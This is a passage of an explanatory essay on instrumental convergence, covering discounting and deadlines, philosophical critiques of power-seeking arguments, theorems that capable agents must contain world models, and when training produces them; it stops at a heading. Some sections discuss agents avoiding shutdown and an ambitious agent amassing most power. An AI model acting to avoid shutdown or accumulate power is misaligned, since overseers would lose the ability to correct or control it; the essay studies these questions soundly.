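With a fixed deadline, finishing early gains the agent nothing. Suppose it has 40 hours, and 8 hours of study would double its speed. If the job would take 30 hours without study, the extra speed is useless. If the job would take 60, the agent will fail unless it studies, in which case it will finish after 38. If the job would take 100, it will fail either way. The reason to learn is therefore strongest when the agent would miss the deadline without study but can meet it with study. The agent with the 30-hour job also has 10 hours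 to spare. If it cares about nothing else, it can use them to check its work, as the paperclip agent does.

How much an agent should improve before a deadline also depends on whether improvement speeds up further improvement. Suppose the agent wants to finish the 60-hour job as soon as possible, and every 8-hour round of study doubles its working speed. It should study for two rounds and finish after 31 hours, because it would take 38 hours with one round and 31.5 with three. If each round also doubles the speed at which it studies, the rounds take 8 hours, 4 hours, 2 hours and so on. The agent then finishes earlier with every extra round, with the total time approaching 16 hours. In that case, even an agent that cares only about this week would have reason to improve itself as far as it could.

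Some kinds of learning can't speed up like this. A robot that thinks a thousand times faster can read a thousand times as many maps, but it still has to wait until rush hour to see what rush-hour traffic is like. A short horizon therefore prevents learning that depends on slow events much more reliably than it prevents learning from reading or calculation.

### Why discounting sets no stopping date

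In footnote 17, Bostrom asks whether an agent that discounts the future would eventually stop expanding into space. He supposes that the agent discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light limits their growth to a polynomial rate, in proportion to some power of the time elapsed. Exponential decline eventually outpaces polynomial growth, so resources acquired in the distant future are worth almost nothing to the agent today. But the cost of acquiring them also lies in the distant future, and Bostrom notes that the agent discounts it by the same amount, "modulo a constant factor". The agent can therefore still have reason to launch one more probe 100 million years from now.

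For learning, that constant factor can decide the matter. Suppose an investment made at time $t$ costs $c$ and returns $r$ after a delay of $d$ turns. With a discount factor $\gamma$, its value today is

$$\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma^{d}r-c\right).$$

The date $t$ changes the size of this value, but the value is positive exactly when $\gamma^d r$ is greater than $c$. The same investment is therefore worthwhile either at every date or at none. So exponential discounting can prevent an agent from ever investing, but it sets no date at which the agent stops. This is why the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 refused the survey of its town every time it considered it.

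The constant factor $\gamma^d$ accounts for the delay between spending resources and getting the benefit. It hardly matters for a probe that takes few resources to build and can claim a whole solar system and copy itself, because the return is so large. Learning often gives a modest return after a long delay, so the delay matters more. At a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement that brings its benefit next turn must return 1.05 times the resources spent on it to be worthwhile. The required return rises to 1.67 times if the benefit comes after ten turns, and 13 times if it comes after fifty.

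Bostrom's argument also requires later investments to be about as good as earlier ones. This may hold for new territory, but an agent that learns the most useful things first will find that later improvements take more resources and help less. At some point it should stop, even though its discount factor hasn't changed. The argument also fails if there is a real end date, because the agent still spends the resources up front but loses any benefits that would arrive after that date.

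### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

Several philosophers have recently disputed Bostrom's inference from the usefulness of certain means to the claim that agents will pursue them. Most of the dispute is about power and resources, but much of it also applies to knowledge. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, most people would find it useful to speak ten languages, but very few try to learn them.

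Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. On the version based on probability, one action promotes a goal relative to another if it makes success more likely. For almost any goal, trying to acquire extreme resources is better than trying to acquire none, but this is worrying only if agents often have to choose between those two options. The worrying claim is that trying to acquire extreme resources is better than trying to acquire moderate ones, which Sharadin argues is false for many goals. In the case of knowledge, a robot that has to deliver a parcel does better to study the whole town than to learn nothing, but it usually does better still to look up the address and set off.

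Sharadin's example is the goal of buying a stick of gum right now, which he says is just as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million. Bostrom could reply that the million would slightly raise the chance of success, for instance by paying for a guard in case someone steals the dollar on the way to the shop. Sharadin's test counts any increase in probability, so the kind of checking Bostrom describes, which uses up nothing the agent needs, would pass it, but learning that delays the purchase would not.

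Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. When a delivery robot looks up an address, the parcel gets no closer to the door, so on this account the lookup doesn't promote the delivery. This makes the account a poor explanation of why agents learn things, and Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with one based on probability.

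David Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Both points apply to knowledge. A robot with scruples might look up a customer's address without breaking in to learn the layout of the house, and looking up addresses doesn't show that it would try to learn everything. But the first point depends on the agent having other values to restrain it, and an agent with only one narrow goal has none.

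### When the knowledge is free

These objections rely on what an agent gives up to pursue something, so they have less force when it gives up nothing to gain knowledge. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney considers an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence towards one option over another: the agent is at least as likely to choose it, more likely to choose it, or certain to choose it.

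Free information always meets the weakest standard, because the agent can ignore it. It meets the strongest only if looking expands the agent's options in every direction. This requires that the agent could not have ruled out any outcome without looking. If looking does expand its options this way, the agent would also accept a small loss or risk in order to look, but how much depends on its goals.

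Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random. He proves that in a one-off choice between any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But information is useful only if the agent makes another choice after receiving it. For choices made in stages, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave more choices for later, which would often favour learning first.

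Gallow and Tarsney still differ on what counts as an outcome. Gallow thinks that outcomes in real decisions include the agent's own choices, so Sia could prefer not to know what the future will bring. In Tarsney's argument, delivering a parcel is the same outcome whether or not the agent looked at a map first. Tarsney's assumption better fits an agent with a narrow goal, because an agent that ranks outcomes only by whether parcels arrive doesn't care whether it looked at a map.

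In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. But he finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, and he suspects that enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia, his hypothetical agent, can't predict what she would choose afterwards. That bias could work against the bias towards having more choices later. Replying to a critic, Gallow writes that he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

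He also gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent with an open-ended goal has reason to remain ignorant. Sia wants as many paperclips as possible, and a perfect predictor has already given her 100 if it foresaw that she would later hand one back. If she learns what it predicted, she will have no reason to hand one back, so she should expect that the predictor foresaw this and gave her nothing. If Sia follows evidential decision theory and can't commit her future self to a plan, she should give up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, and expect to end up with 9.

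### Counting options and pleasing agents

Another argument for convergence is based on how many options an action keeps open. Theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 imply that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can't reach any other state. Thorstad objects that we could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland and never leaving.

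An argument that most plans begin with learning would have a similar problem. We could make plans to deliver the parcel at once outnumber plans to study the map first by counting each tune the robot might whistle on the way as a separate plan. The argument that an agent can ignore free information doesn't depend on counting plans, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Tarsney also shows why no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and an agent can either rule out one of them or raise the chance of one to a half. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest perfect should rule out the terrible one, because raising the chance of a perfect one would leave a one-in-six chance of the terrible one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless should raise the chance of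 the perfect one to a half, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to a third.

Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please" from agents that are "hard to please", and a goal with a low ceiling tends to make an agent easy to please. A delivery robot with a small daily quota has most reason to learn about the few things that could stop it, such as ice or a broken lift. A robot whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible has more reason to look for a rare shortcut. Limiting a goal can therefore change what an agent has reason to learn as well as how much.

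Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This claim applies less directly to knowledge, although an agent that expects its goals to change has less reason to learn things that are useful only for its present ones. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the philosophical criticisms of instrumental convergence don't remove the safety concern but change what the empirical evidence needs to show.

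### Whether ambitious agents come to matter most

Even if most possible goals give an agent little reason to learn or acquire much, the most influential agents could be exceptions. For example, 99 agents with modest goals and one with an open-ended goal might start with equal resources. The modest agents stop once they have enough, while the ambitious one keeps learning and doubles its resources every year. After seven years it has more than all the others combined, and so holds most of the power, even though 99% of the agents have little interest in learning more.

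Developers' choices could have a similar effect. Thorstad reports that people who expect AI to be hard to align often argue that it is difficult to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve. If they are right, developers who want useful agents may tend to give them ambitious goals, even if such goals are rare among all possible goals.

Sharadin challenges anyone whose argument relies on open-ended goals to show that many agents would have them. He sees no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended, and he points out that Bostrom meant his argument to work without assumptions about what agents want. The selection argument requires only some agents to be ambitious, but its proponents still have to explain where those agents come from, and they can't do that while staying neutral about agents' goals.

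It also assumes that ambition succeeds. Sharadin notes that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail more disastrously, so the ambitious agent might lose everything in its third year. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to expand or that face equally powerful competitors. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about agents from instrumental convergence in a world where none of them can hope for anything close to absolute power. People could also select against ambition, by copying agents that do a limited job and stop, and switching off the rest.

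The selection argument is about which agents gain influence, so it doesn't directly show that a modest agent has more reason to learn. But the 99 modest agents share a world with the ambitious one. If it could block their deliveries or use up their wire, they have reason to learn what it is likely to do next, however little they want for themselves.

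## What mathematics says a successful agent must know

An agent may need a good world model to succeed even if it has little reason to improve its model. Several theorems concern this need. Each assumes that an agent performs at a certain level and shows what its behaviour must then reveal about its surroundings. None assumes that the agent wants to learn or that it weighs whether learning is worthwhile.

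In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a model if it is good at enough different goals. Anyone who can see how the agent chooses between goals can calculate a model from those choices, even if its designers never built one in.

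### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In state $s$, action $a$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here means an estimate of all these probabilities with a known maximum error. This is stricter than the definitions many AI researchers use.

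A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of simple goals in a fixed order, and its *goal depth* is the number of simple goals in the series. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, of which the agent must complete any one, and its depth is that of the longest. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair takes twelve steps, each a simple goal, the composite goal has depth 12.

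The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns one action without randomness. If its *failure rate* is $\delta$, then on every goal up to depth $n$ it succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed at a goal with probability 0.8, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed with probability at least 0.6.

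### How either-or choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a delivery robot gets across a lifting bridge with probability $p$ each time it tries, and otherwise has to turn back. We know its policy but not $p$. We give it a goal that requires it to either sound its horn or flash its lights, and then try to cross ten times. If it sounds its horn, it succeeds only if at most $k$ attempts get it across, and if it flashes its lights, only if more than $k$ do.

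After the first action, the robot can't improve its chances. It must keep returning to the bridge and driving on, and the number of crossings follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. So it should begin with whichever signal gives it the better chance. If $p$ is 0.7, the chances are:

| $k$ | At most $k$ crossings | More than $k$ crossings | Best first action |
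|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lights |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lights |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Horn |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn |

As we raise $k$, the best robot switches from lights to horn at $k = 7$, the median number of crossings. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, here 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at $k = 70$ and the estimate is 0.695. We need only the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so we never have to watch it cross the bridge.

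A less competent robot gives us a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse signal whenever that signal has at least half the better one's chance of success. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. But it must still flash its lights when $k$ is 5 and sound its horn when $k$ is 8.

We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and next state. This requires only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings.

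### What the error bound implies

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, driving on and getting the specified result, and the opening signal adds one more. Fifty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 101. Theorem 1 of the paper covers agents with failure rate $\delta$ on all goals up to depth $n$, where $n$ is greater than 1. If the true probability of a transition is $p$, the estimate that we can calculate from such an agent's policy differs from it by at most

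$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

For this transition, no guess between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from the truth, so the values for depth 2 are uninformative. The bound becomes informative only beyond depth 3, even for a perfect agent. After that, making the error ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times deeper. For agents that are nearly optimal on very deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter bound, in which part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

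An agent that achieves only 90% of the best possible chance of success needs almost as good a model as an agent that achieves all of it. Even an agent that achieves only 10% must have an accurate model if it can do so on deep enough goals. The theorem applies to goals that are both satiable and narrow, provided there are enough of them. Each goal is satiable because the agent either achieves it or doesn't, and narrow because it concerns only one kind of event, such as crossing a bridge.

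Rare events are an exception. If the bridge collapses on one crossing in a thousand, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the true probability. So a robot could meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating a collapse as impossible. This matches the decision theory, in which an agent already close to the best it can do gains little by learning about unlikely failures.

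The goals require the robot to have the information early, because its first action commits it to one of the two outcomes. If it could watch the bridge for a day before choosing, it could start without the information and still do well, and it would then have reason to watch. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that it deliberately acquired it.

Richens and colleagues conclude that learning to pursue a wide range of goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. No agent can guarantee good performance on deep goals in an environment that nobody can learn to predict, and an agent there may have to learn as it goes.

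### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. This could mean that agents with such goals don't need a model, or only that the method can't detect one. Theorem 2 resolves this ambiguity for strictly myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state they reach immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy is compatible with any single transition probability being anything from 0 to 1.

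The proof treats an optimal myopic policy as a list that gives, for each starting state and each set of target states, the action most likely to reach the targets. If every action in an environment has the same transition probabilities, all the actions are equally good, so any list of actions is optimal. The shared probability of reaching a particular state could have any value, so we can't infer it from the list.

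But a myopic policy can still reveal which action is more likely to reach a state. If we know that a robot's policy is optimal, and it turns left at a junction when its goal is to be at the depot on the next step, then turning left is at least as likely to get it there as turning right. The proof relies on this fact, since it defines the optimal choice as the action with the highest probability of success. We can't learn how likely either action is to succeed, however, because the robot would turn left whether the chances were 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, 0.51 and 0.50, or 0.011 and 0.010.

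These examples show that the result doesn't depend on exact ties. We can make the actions in any environment almost alike by supposing that on 99% of steps the same random process decides what happens, whatever the agent does. The best action for every target stays the same, while the probabilities can change to almost any values.

A myopic agent may therefore need to know a lot, though only comparisons. With 20 states there are over a million possible sets of targets, and an agent that is optimal for all of them must choose a best action for each set from every starting state. These comparisons would count as part of a world model under a broad definition, because they are information about the results of the agent's actions.

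Theorem 2 also shows only that a model isn't necessary, so a myopic agent may still have one. It could contain a detailed simulator of the whole town and use it only to decide whether to turn left. Its choices might be the same as those of an agent with only a list of best turns. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss this kind of knowledge, and that examining an agent's internal activity may find it.

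### Depth is not duration, and one goal is not enough

Richens and colleagues often describe deep goals as having a long horizon, but depth is the number of sub-goals, however long they take. "Eventually reach the depot" has depth one even if the trip takes a year. In their setting, even a robot that wandered at random would achieve it with probability 1, because there is no deadline and the robot can never get permanently stuck. A fast machine might complete a goal of depth 201 in a second. An agent that cares only about what happens today could therefore need an accurate model, if today's goals have enough sub-goals.

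Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to an agent that is myopic only in that it ignores everything after its current episode. If the episode is a working day with hundreds of ordered tasks, Theorem 1 applies, provided the agent can handle a wide enough range of such tasks.

The proof of Theorem 1 needs a family of goals, not just one deep goal. Suppose the robot has only the bridge goal with $k = 7$. If it is optimal and sounds its horn, we learn only that $p$ is no more than about 0.74. To find $p$ more precisely, we need to know what the robot would do for other values of $k$. To recover the whole model, we need a similar family for each transition, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities.

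The theorem assumes the agent is competent at all goals up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only a small subset of them. If the robot is competent at just the goals about the bridge, its choices reveal the bridge's probability, even if it knows nothing about the rest of the town. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) takes this idea further and suggests, citing earlier work, that agents may not need a uniformly accurate model, but do need high accuracy for the transitions that decide whether they succeed.

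A narrow goal therefore reduces how much of the world an agent has to know about, but not always how accurately it has to know the part that still matters. An agent with one fixed route may need to know only that the route works, but the single goal of delivering parcels to any address, by any deadline and on any budget, can include many different problems.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

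Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though each change comes with a condition.

If the agent can act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between horn and lights would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the value of $k$, and we could learn nothing about the bridge from its choices. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better signal whenever the two chances of success are far enough apart, so we can still find roughly where it switches. But the bound on the error is weaker. For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the bound for an optimal agent is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 in the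 original theorem. With a failure rate of 0.4, it is about 0.28 instead of 0.13.

Cifuentes thinks it reasonable that random agents need to know less, since randomness can replace understanding in other areas too. For example, a fast randomized test for prime numbers relies on well-known facts about arithmetic, while the corresponding test without randomness relies on deeper mathematics.

The result also holds if the agent can't see the true state, and even if every state looks the same to it. A robot that can't see the bridge can't tell when it has reached it. But the goals have no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it happens to drive onto the bridge often enough, without ever finding out that it has achieved its goal. The robot needs knowledge only for its first decision, between horn and lights, and to make that decision well it must have the right information about the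 bridge.

This extension depends on two conditions. First, the goals refer to true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Second, the agent loses nothing by being slow. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if the agent had to trade success against speed, as an agent with a deadline does. A robot with an hour to cross the bridge ten times can't rely on wandering, so its choice of signal would also depend on how well it can find its way.

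Cifuentes's third extension uses much simpler goals. With ten attempts, an original goal combines 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, each of which counts towards either horn or lights. The new goals have only two alternatives each, such as one success or four failures in a row. Suppose $p$ is 0.3. An optimal agent will bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.343) rather than one success (0.3), but on one success rather than four failures in a row (0.240). From those two choices alone, we can infer that $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

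With this method, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound. The agent still has to make good choices about every transition whose probability we want to recover. But it needs less general ability than the original theorem suggested, so more agents with limited goals may need accurate knowledge of the transitions their goals involve.

### The good regulator theorem

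Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in 1970, in a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it minimises the outcome's entropy.

Conant and Ashby proved that a good regulator with no unnecessary randomness always responds to the same state in the same way. Otherwise, it would sometimes produce one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, and it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the one that was already more common. They called this fixed pattern of responses a model of the system.

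In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that this is a strange use of the word "model". The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a device that copied its input would count as a model of a very complex system. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count too. A heater that is always on responds the same way to every temperature, but its behaviour contains no information about how temperatures change.

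Later versions cover a regulator that sees only part of the system. Wentworth shows that the best and simplest regulator then responds identically to any two observations that give it the same *posterior*, meaning the probabilities of the system's possible states given what it has observed. He proves this for regulators that maximise expected utility, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves it for those that minimise entropy. These theorems concern only behaviour, as the 2025 post notes. A regulator that acts as if it first calculated the posterior could be a fixed table of responses.

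Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, because one with some unnecessary randomness could perform just as well. In their version, a regulator is good if, from some starting point, it can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range forever, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it senses new things.

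This covers every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is in one of its acceptable positions. The beliefs we would attribute to a detective, by contrast, change with each new clue. So even if every good regulator has a model, a particular agent may not need to know much.

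### When the agent doesn't know which problem it will face

Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator two rounds of information. It first receives some data about the system and stores a summary. It then finds out which of several decision problems, or "games", it faces and chooses an action using only the summary and this new information. It must play every game optimally while storing as little as possible.

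Suppose a robot reads a report in the morning from which it can work out the probability $q$ that a bridge will be open. Later it learns which delivery it has to make. Using the bridge is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while the ferry is worth $c$ either way, where $c$ depends on the delivery. The robot should therefore use the bridge if $q$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 0.6 for every delivery, the robot has to remember only whether $q$ is above 0.6. If $c$ could be either 0.3 or 0.6, it has to remember which of three ranges $q$ is in. If $c$ could be anything between 0 and 1, it has to remember $q$ exactly.

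Wentworth proves the general version of this. If, for any two different posteriors, there is at least one possible game in which the best action differs, then the smallest summary that still allows optimal play distinguishes between all the different posteriors and discards everything else in the data. A collection of games may be varied in some ways and still not meet this condition. For example, if there are two bridges, the robot has to remember whether they tend to close on the same days if some deliveries use both, but not if every delivery uses only one.

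The result also depends on memory being limited. A robot with unlimited memory could keep the whole morning report and work out what it needed once it knew which delivery to make.

One objection to Wentworth's claim that the summary itself is a model is that different systems can share the same optimal summary. Suppose a report is either red or green. In one town, the bridge will be open with probability 0.9 after a red report and 0.2 after a green one. In another town, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. A robot in either town can store "red" or "green", and the stored word doesn't reveal which town it is in. Only the way the robot acts on the word differs. After a red report, the first robot uses the bridge whenever the ferry is worth less than 0.9, and the second only when it is worth less than 0.6. The posterior is therefore contained in the summary and the strategies together.

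The robot in the bridge example has one kind of task and one source of uncertainty, but it still needs an exact probability because the ferry's value varies. The "games" can be different circumstances in which an agent pursues a single narrow goal, rather than different final goals.

### One narrow goal in a changing world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related result for an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. The agent needs a causal model to do well under enough different changes. A causal model represents what affects what, as well as which things tend to occur together.

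A robot's only goal is to keep parcels dry at a reasonable cost. It can wrap a parcel, which costs 0.3, or leave it unwrapped and lose 1 if it rains, so it should wrap the parcel if the chance of rain is above 0.3. The usual chance of rain is $r$, which we don't know. We tell the robot that with probability $q$ someone will make it rain by seeding the clouds, which makes the chance of rain $q+(1-q)r$. If the robot is optimal and starts wrapping parcels when $q$ reaches 0.125, the chance of rain at that point must be 0.3, so $r$ is 0.2. This is the same method as with the horn and lights, except that we vary the environment and keep the goal fixed.

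Changes of this kind can also reveal causes. Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and tends to bring rain, so a falling needle is usually a good reason to wrap the parcel. But if the robot knows someone has pushed the needle down by hand, it should ignore the needle. The robot can't learn this from records of past needle positions and rainfall, because they would look the same if the needle caused the rain. A robot that responds correctly to both a pushed needle and a real drop in pressure must have information about what causes what.

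Richens and Everitt consider changes that alter a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, along with random mixtures of such changes. They prove that for almost all tasks in their setting, the optimal policies for all these changes determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them.

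"Almost all" leaves out some finely balanced cases. For example, one variable might affect how spread out another is without changing its average. If the agent's expected utility depends only on that average, the agent can ignore the first variable.

A more important restriction of the theorem is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment in any way that then affects the agent's utility. Wrapping a parcel meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather. Driving a delivery van through traffic doesn't meet it, because the route changes where the van will be and what happens next. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a good policy for each change, as if it always knew what had changed. It doesn't show how an agent would notice that someone had tampered with the barometer.

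Within these limits, a narrow goal restricts which variables the agent has to know about, but not how well it has to know them. The parcel robot may need an accurate causal model of the weather, even though it has only one goal and makes one decision per parcel. If its environment never changed, it could manage with a simple rule about the needle.

Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two features of the environment change together at each step, and one causes the other. An agent that knows the probability of each combined result can plan for any goal in that environment without knowing which feature is the cause. It needs to know the cause only if someone might change one of the features directly. Even an agent with a single goal can therefore need causal knowledge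 if its environment is unstable.

In the other direction, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decision for any goal that depends on the same variables, under an even wider range of changes. A robot that could keep parcels dry in all conditions would therefore have the information it needed to choose a good day for a picnic, even though that isn't its goal.

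## What training on one task or over a short span rewards

Two robots can do a task equally well but know very different things about the world. One works out from its sensor readings whether a bridge is open and then decides what to do, while the other has learned only which readings go with which decision. Training will probably produce whichever robot has the simpler solution, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions over complex ones that fit the training data equally well.

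Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove several theorems about this. In their setup, $d$ hidden variables, each 1 or −1, determine everything the network observes and can be worked out from those observations. A task is a function that gives the right answer for every observation. Learning a world model means recovering the hidden variables. This is only part of a world model in the usual sense, because it covers the present state of the world but not how that state will change.

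Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its *degree*. They write the function as a sum of products of its inputs, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one product. For example, the larger of two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2$, which has degree 2. If a network works in stages, they add up the degrees of all the functions it computes. They assume the learner finds the solution with the lowest total degree.

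### One task

Suppose a robot has a light sensor and a sensor on each of two bridges, north and south. By day, a bridge sensor reads 1 if the bridge is open and −1 if it is closed. At night, these readings are reversed. The light sensor reads 1 by day and −1 at night, so the robot can tell whether a bridge is open by multiplying that bridge's reading by the light reading.

The robot's only task is to report whether the two bridges are in the same state. It could work out the state of each bridge, at degree 2 each, and then compare them, which adds 2 more and brings the total to 6. It could instead multiply the two bridge readings, which works because both are reversed at night and the reversals cancel. This direct solution has degree 2, and a robot that uses it never works out whether either bridge is open.

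By Theorem 4.1, a direct solution to a single task is never more complex than one that goes through a representation of the hidden variables. The proof merges the indirect solution's two stages into one function from observations to answers, and shows that this function's degree is at most the sum of the degrees of the representation's parts. A learner biased toward less complex solutions therefore has no reason to build the representation for one task alone.

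### Many tasks

Now suppose the robot must decide whether to cross the north bridge, decide whether to warn customers of a delay, and estimate how many minutes the trip will take. All three tasks depend on whether the bridge is open. Solving each one directly takes degree 2, for a total of 6. If the robot first works out whether the bridge is open, that step takes degree 2, but each task then needs only degree 1. The total is 5, so the shared representation is now simpler.

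Theorem 4.3 generalises this. A task's saving is the degree of its simplest direct solution minus the degree it needs once the representation is available. Using the shared representation is simpler overall if the total saving across tasks is greater than the complexity of the representation itself. The network can compute each of the $d$ hidden variables with a function of degree at most $d$, so the representation's complexity is at most $d^2$. With 10 hidden variables, this is at most 100, so if the saving is 4 per task, more than 25 tasks are enough.

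This is a worst case. If each of the 10 hidden variables needed only degree 3, the representation would have a complexity of 30, and eight tasks would be enough. But adding tasks doesn't help if the representation doesn't lower their degree. Comparing the two bridges has degree 2 with or without it, so a thousand tasks like that would give the learner no reason to find out which bridge is open.

The mix of tasks also affects which representation the learner acquires. In Theorem 4.4, tasks are drawn at random from all possible functions of the hidden variables. As the number of tasks grows, every representation that preserves enough information becomes equally complex on average, because each makes some tasks simpler and others harder. In Theorem 4.8, simple functions of the hidden variables are somewhat more common among the tasks, and the learner recovers the variables themselves, although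 it may reorder them or swap 1 and −1. The proof requires an unlimited number of tasks, some of which must have a single hidden variable as their answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second requirement is often unnecessary.

A "task" here is a question with an answer, so one narrow goal can include many tasks, such as predicting delays and choosing routes, that depend on the same few facts. The theorems also don't depend on how long tasks last, so a thousand one-second tasks favour a shared representation as much as a thousand year-long ones. Richens and colleagues proved that a strictly myopic agent can succeed without knowing the probabilities in its environment, but training on varied short tasks may still teach it to represent the hidden state.

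### Where the simplicity argument is weakest

Two solutions that fit the training data equally well can behave very differently on other data. In Theorem 4.9, the learner trains only on cases where few of the hidden variables are −1 and is then tested on all cases. For certain complex tasks with answers of 1 or −1, the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0, while a solution built on the hidden variables makes no errors. The theorem covers only tasks that the hidden variables make much simpler.

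Which solution is simplest also depends on the network's architecture. Zhang and colleagues prove that an unsuitable architecture can lead a network to learn a scrambled version of the hidden variables. In a small experiment, standard networks trained to fit curves did well within the training range but went wrong outside it. Networks in which half the units either passed on their input unchanged or squared it did much better. A similar change helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predict the paths of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. Both versions of the transformer had almost no error on the training data.

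The theorems also assume that training finds the simplest solution, but when many tasks share a network, learning one can interfere with learning another. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single world model on eight Atari games at once. It soon mastered simple games such as Pong, but on Seaquest its performance improved and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to updates that helped one game but hurt another, with the easier games dominating. The most effective remedy was a "mixture of experts", in which different inputs pass through different parts of the network. With this and other changes, one model performed about as well as separate agents trained on one game each. The remedy worked by letting the games share less of the network, so training on more tasks doesn't automatically produce one common model.

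### Which facts a planner can get wrong

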